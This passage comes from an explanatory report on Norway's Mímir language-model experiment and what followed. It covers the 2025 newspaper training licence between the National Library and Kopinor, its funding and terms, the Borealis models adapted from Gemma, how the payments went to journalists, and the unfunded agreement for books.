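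*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 study of whether readers prefer a model's prose to that of expert writers, gives more direct evidence that books can improve the ability Mímir did not test. It reports that "expert-level AI writing" emerged after extra training on high-quality books. This does not contradict the Norwegian finding, because a model can write better stories and still do worse on a punctuation test, but it means that the −1.40% figure is a poor estimate of how much novels would help a developer who wants a model to write fiction.

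The tests have improved since 2024. *NorEval* (2025), a published set of Norwegian tests developed from Mímir's, includes human baselines, the scores that people get on the same tasks. These help show whether a model that gains a few per cent is close to human performance or still far below it.

In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) argue that Mímir left open how much fiction contributes to understanding culture. They want future comparisons to control the amount of training and to test whether a model can interpret a text and defend its reading. Their example is a story by the Danish author Karen Blixen, which compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect the image with her approaching death and another might find it funny, and both could be right. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that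 literary scholars judge whether the model has made factual errors, how well it supports its reading and how plausible that reading is. They have not yet shown that scholars would agree closely enough for such a test to be reliable.

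## From the results to a paid newspaper licence, 2024 to 2026

Mímir led to a paid licence for newspapers but not for books. On 19 December 2025 the National Library and Kopinor signed an agreement under which the state pays NOK 45 million a year to train language models on Norwegian newspapers. The library released its first models trained on this text in 2026. It has also agreed terms for books with Kopinor, but the government has not funded them.

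### The withheld models

The Mímir partners had intended to keep only the models trained on the extended collection to themselves, but they also withheld the base models. The base collection included some newspapers that the library could use under the older Language Technology Use agreements, and some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements. The partners instead released "core" models, which they had trained without about one billion words of newspaper text. Here "core" is the name of a text collection, not a reference to the experiment's four core models.

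The billion words made up only about 2.5% of base. If they were already in base, that may also explain why the protected text added in extended is about a billion words smaller than the separate totals for books and newspapers.

The dispute gave the library a practical reason to want a new licence, because neither the older agreements nor the consent given for Mímir was a secure basis for publishing models.

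### A year of negotiations

In autumn 2024, according to Brygfjeld, the library and the rights holders' organisations used Mímir's results to work out principles for a possible agreement. Minutes from Nasjonalbiblioteket (2024) show that by 15 October the library had been assigned to find out whether agreements could compensate rights holders for training. It hoped to deliver more models from 2025. The government then asked it to negotiate.

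Brygfjeld expected the talks in the first few months of 2025, but they lasted until December. There were separate talks on newspapers and books, according to Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026). In 2025 Kopinor's member organisations authorised it to manage the rights to use works in AI, which partly met the writers' 2023 demand for control over permission. MBL, the media businesses' association, negotiated the newspaper agreement, and Kopinor signed it.

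### The grants for 2025 and 2026

The state began paying for the models before it had a licence. In the 2025 budget, parliament asked the library to provide language models for Norwegian society and allocated NOK 20 million for the library's organisation and its own computing, plus another NOK 20 million for computing through Sigma2. The year before, the extra allocation for language technology had been NOK 3 million. The library spent 2025 starting the work and recruiting people, according to Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026).

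For 2026 the culture ministry continued the library's NOK 20 million and added NOK 45 million to pay for newspapers, according to its grant letter of 29 January (Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet, *Statsbudsjettet 2026*). Sigma2's share also continued, at NOK 20.7 million a year according to its *Government Secures Norway's Short-Term Computing Needs* (2025).

| Year | NOK | Purpose | Ministry |
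|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | The library's organisation and computing | Culture and Equality |
| 2025 | 20 million | Computing through Sigma2 | Unclear, probably Education and Research |
| 2026 | 20 million | The library's work on models | Culture and Equality |
| 2026 | 45 million | Payment for newspapers | Culture and Equality |
| 2026 | 20.7 million | Computing through Sigma2 | Unclear, probably Education and Research |

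Neither Brygfjeld nor Sigma2 names the ministry that funded the computing. It was most likely the Ministry of Education and Research, because its agency Sikt owns Sigma2, but it could also have been the digitalisation ministry.

The 2026 grants total about NOK 86 million, slightly more than half of it for text. The newspapers' NOK 45 million is less than half of the NOK 100 million that the writers' organisations proposed in 2023, and it does not cover books.

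### What the licence permits

Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* lets the library copy newspaper text, train models on it and give the models away. It does not cover photographs, sound, video, or text from magazines, weeklies and the specialised press.

The library may not pass the newspaper text on to others. A company that wants the text for its own models has to make a separate agreement with the rights holders, and the library will then help deliver it. Norwegian universities may publish models they train on the text for research, but only under the library's licence terms and only if the library has a legal basis for sharing the text with them.

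The newspapers also wanted protection against competition from the models. The library may not train or distribute specialised models that can deliver media and news services. Anyone else who uses its models must accept the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), which prohibits services whose main purpose is to summarise, copy or replace the newspapers. It also prohibits deliberately recreating the training text. Because of these conditions, the library does not call the models open source, although businesses may use them free of charge.

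Publishers that leave their newspapers in the collection are exempt from the ban on competing news services, which gives them a reason to stay. The library has to watch for breaches by others, send warnings and, if necessary, withdraw a user's licence. Enforcing the ban may be difficult because people can download the models and run them on their own machines.

Forfatterforbundet, the authors' union, had wanted commercial users to pay for their own licence. Instead, the state pays a fixed sum on behalf of everybody, however much a company earns from the models.

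Rights holders can withdraw their works before or after training, but withdrawal affects only future models. They can also list individual articles for removal, for example because of defamation or privacy, and the library must check the list every three months. If so many withdraw that the remaining text no longer represents the newspapers' languages, genres and periods, the library can ask for new terms or terminate the agreement.

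### How old the newspapers must be

The scope clause covers newspapers published in Norway "up to one year from the date of publication". Read literally, this would let the library use an article only during its first year and would exclude the whole archive. But both parties say the agreement covers older material, which Kopinor describes as "more than one year old" and Nasjonalbiblioteket as one year old or older.

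On its AI website, the National Library of Norway supplies what seems to be missing from the clause by counting the year from the publication "of the model", so the cutoff moves forward with each new release. This makes better commercial sense, because a newspaper earns most from recent articles and has little reason to license only those.

The library's practice matches the parties' descriptions. Its August 2026 model used text with a cutoff of 1 January 2025. In November, Greger (2026) reported in the journalists' trade paper *Journalisten* that the library could so far train only on content from 2024 or earlier (*Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*). A moving limit of exactly one year would by then have allowed most of 2025, so the parties may be counting in whole calendar years.

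### Writers outside Kopinor's organisations

Extended collective licensing, which the writers had suggested in 2023, could make the agreement cover people whom Kopinor does not represent. For that, the Norwegian Industrial Property Office has to approve Kopinor as a representative organisation for the uses in the agreement. Kopinor describes itself in its annual report as approved for extended licences in general, but it is unclear whether this approval includes training language models or whether the office has made a separate decision.

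If the extended licence turns out not to cover the training, the parties will share the cost of outsiders' claims equally. Kopinor is responsible for other claims over use that the library has paid for.

The law may also change. In March 2026 the culture ministry presented a bill to implement the 2019 EU directive, including its rules on text and data mining. Kopinor has already drafted notices that rights holders can use to opt their works out of such mining. The notices also refer developers to Kopinor for a licence. Its chief executive, Hege Munch Gundersen, considers the directive outdated and wants AI policy to be based on rights holders' freedom to make agreements. If the bill becomes law, the newspapers' bargaining position will depend partly on whether they have opted out.

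### Price and duration

The annual payment rises with the consumer price index from 2027. Neither the agreement nor the grant letter explains how the parties arrived at NOK 45 million. Pernille Børset, MBL's head of legal affairs, told Greger that it had been hard to find a clear level because nobody had done this before. The agreement cites Mímir as its basis, but the project could not provide a price.

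The agreement lasts at least two years. Either party can end it from 1 January 2028 by giving notice by the end of September 2027. Otherwise it continues one year at a time. Either party can leave earlier if the other commits a serious breach and does not correct it within 30 days, or if important assumptions behind the agreement change.

Models that the library has already published remain available after termination, and the newspapers cannot remove their text from them. The state could therefore stop paying after two years and keep the models, though they would gradually become outdated. Børset said MBL would assess the terms and the size of the payment. She and the journalists' union NJ expected the arrangement to continue.

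### The Borealis models

The library released its first Borealis models on 26 May 2026. It adapted all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 3. Each came in a full and an open version. The only difference in their training data was that the full version also had about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and introductions, which the library had made from licensed newspapers.

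The National Library of Norway (2026) reported that the full models did slightly better on some measures. This is weak evidence for the value of newspapers, because the full models also had more exercises in total. The library called the result encouraging but expected larger differences only after training on the articles themselves.

The library presented models with that training on 10 August. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reported that they were the first models for Bokmål and Nynorsk to use protected newspaper text in both the main training and the fine-tuning. *Norsk KI-modell skal slåss mot tek-gigantene* (Aas and Larsen, 2026) reported that the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, called it a red-letter day. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) reported that the library used LUMI and the Norwegian supercomputer Olivia,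 which Sigma2 is expanding because of demand for AI development.

The library's AI lab released a preview of one Borealis 2 model on 21 August. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview* gives the amounts of training text. The lab continued training Google's Gemma 4 on a collection of 47.6 billion words, in which some texts appear several times. The licensed newspapers account for 3.5 billion words, or 6.4 billion with repetition. The lab repeated the Nynorsk articles ten times, which raised Nynorsk from 9% of the original articles to half of the newspaper text in the training collection. The first year's payment of NOK 45 million works out at about 13 kroner per thousand words of original newspaper text.

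Mímir had used 9.0 billion words of newspapers. The licensed amount may be smaller because the licence excludes some material or because publishers withdrew, but the lab gives no reason.

The choice of Gemma drew criticism. Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, welcomed the launch as an important step towards Norwegian control of AI. He also thought it showed how far the country was from real digital sovereignty, since Norway had paid for the text but the underlying model belonged to Google.

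The library's decision to continue training Gemma, a foreign model, also weakens the connection between the licence and the experiment. The Mímir researchers found very little benefit from protected text when they continued training Mistral 7B. Gemma is newer, and training on newspapers may still improve its knowledge of Norway in ways that Mímir's tests missed. The lab gave no test scores with the preview, so it is too early to tell.

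Section 11 of the agreement allows for this choice. It does not cover any training a model had before the library started working on it. This is a little awkward, because the preamble criticises "global technology giants" for developing AI largely through unlawful use of copyrighted works. A licence for Norwegian newspapers cannot settle whether Google had permission for the text it used. The agreement does give the library permission to use the newspapers and publish the result, and the library needs that permission whether or not the models improve much.

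### How the newspapers divided the money

Kopinor paid Norwegian rights holders a record NOK 263 million in September 2026, including the NOK 45 million for newspapers, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. MBL announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* on 18 November 2026 that the newspaper money was ready for distribution.

Publishers keep half of the licence money, and the people who wrote the articles get the other half. Because the library uses only text for training, photographers and video journalists get nothing. MBL and NJ set some money aside for freelancers and the news agency NTB, then divided the rest among the companies whose newspapers are in the library's collection. Within each company, the journalists share equally, whether or not they belong to the union.

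Greger reports that a typical payment would be NOK 2,000 to 4,000, though some journalists could receive up to NOK 10,000. Payments are often higher at small local papers. *Aftenposten* gets about NOK 450,000, far more than a local paper such as *Fjuken*, but divides it among many more people. NJ's leader, Dag Idar Tryggestad, said that paying people according to their individual contributions would require administrative staff and use up millions of kroner.

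For most journalists this is a small addition to a salary. Tryggestad and MBL's Geir Engen said the money was not their main reason for supporting the agreement. Tryggestad considered it historic that the state had recognised the value of journalists' work. Engen thought the newspapers would give models more reliable information and help them understand Norwegian conditions.

### Why books are not covered

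The immediate reason is a lack of money. In her foreword to Kopinor's annual report, Gundersen writes that the parties to the book talks had agreed on terms, but according to a later chapter, negotiations had continued into 2026. By October 2026 the agreement was finished but not yet funded.

The government presented its proposed 2027 budget on 7 October. It included money for the newspapers' second year but none for books. A week later Gundersen, Trine Skei Grande of the publishers' association Forleggerforeningen and Cathrine Sandnes of the non-fiction writers' association NFFO protested in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026). The title means "half done is not well done" and is addressed to Jaffery. They accused the government of abandoning its own project halfway and reminded Jaffery that a year earlier she had called it important for Norwegian language and culture.

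They also argued that newspapers can't replace books, because newspapers contain current language, news and public debate, while books have long connected texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and a greater variety of genres. The library can use little book text at present. The collection for the Borealis 2 preview has 0.37 billion words from scanned books, presumably out of copyright, compared with 18.1 billion words of books in Mímir.

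The three organisations also cite Mímir, but its results only partly support them, because adding books to newspapers did not clearly raise the average score. On these figures, a ministry that could afford only one agreement would have had some reason to choose newspapers, although the tests were poorly suited to measuring what a model might learn from novels.

It is not known whether the results influenced the government's choice. The grant letter gives no reason for starting with newspapers. Newspapers may have been easier to start with because MBL could negotiate for the newspaper companies, whereas books involve separate organisations for fiction writers, non-fiction writers, translators and publishers.

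The book agreement could still receive money, because Parliament can change the government's budget proposal. Parliament dealt with the culture ministry's budgets for 2024 and 2026 in mid-to-late December.
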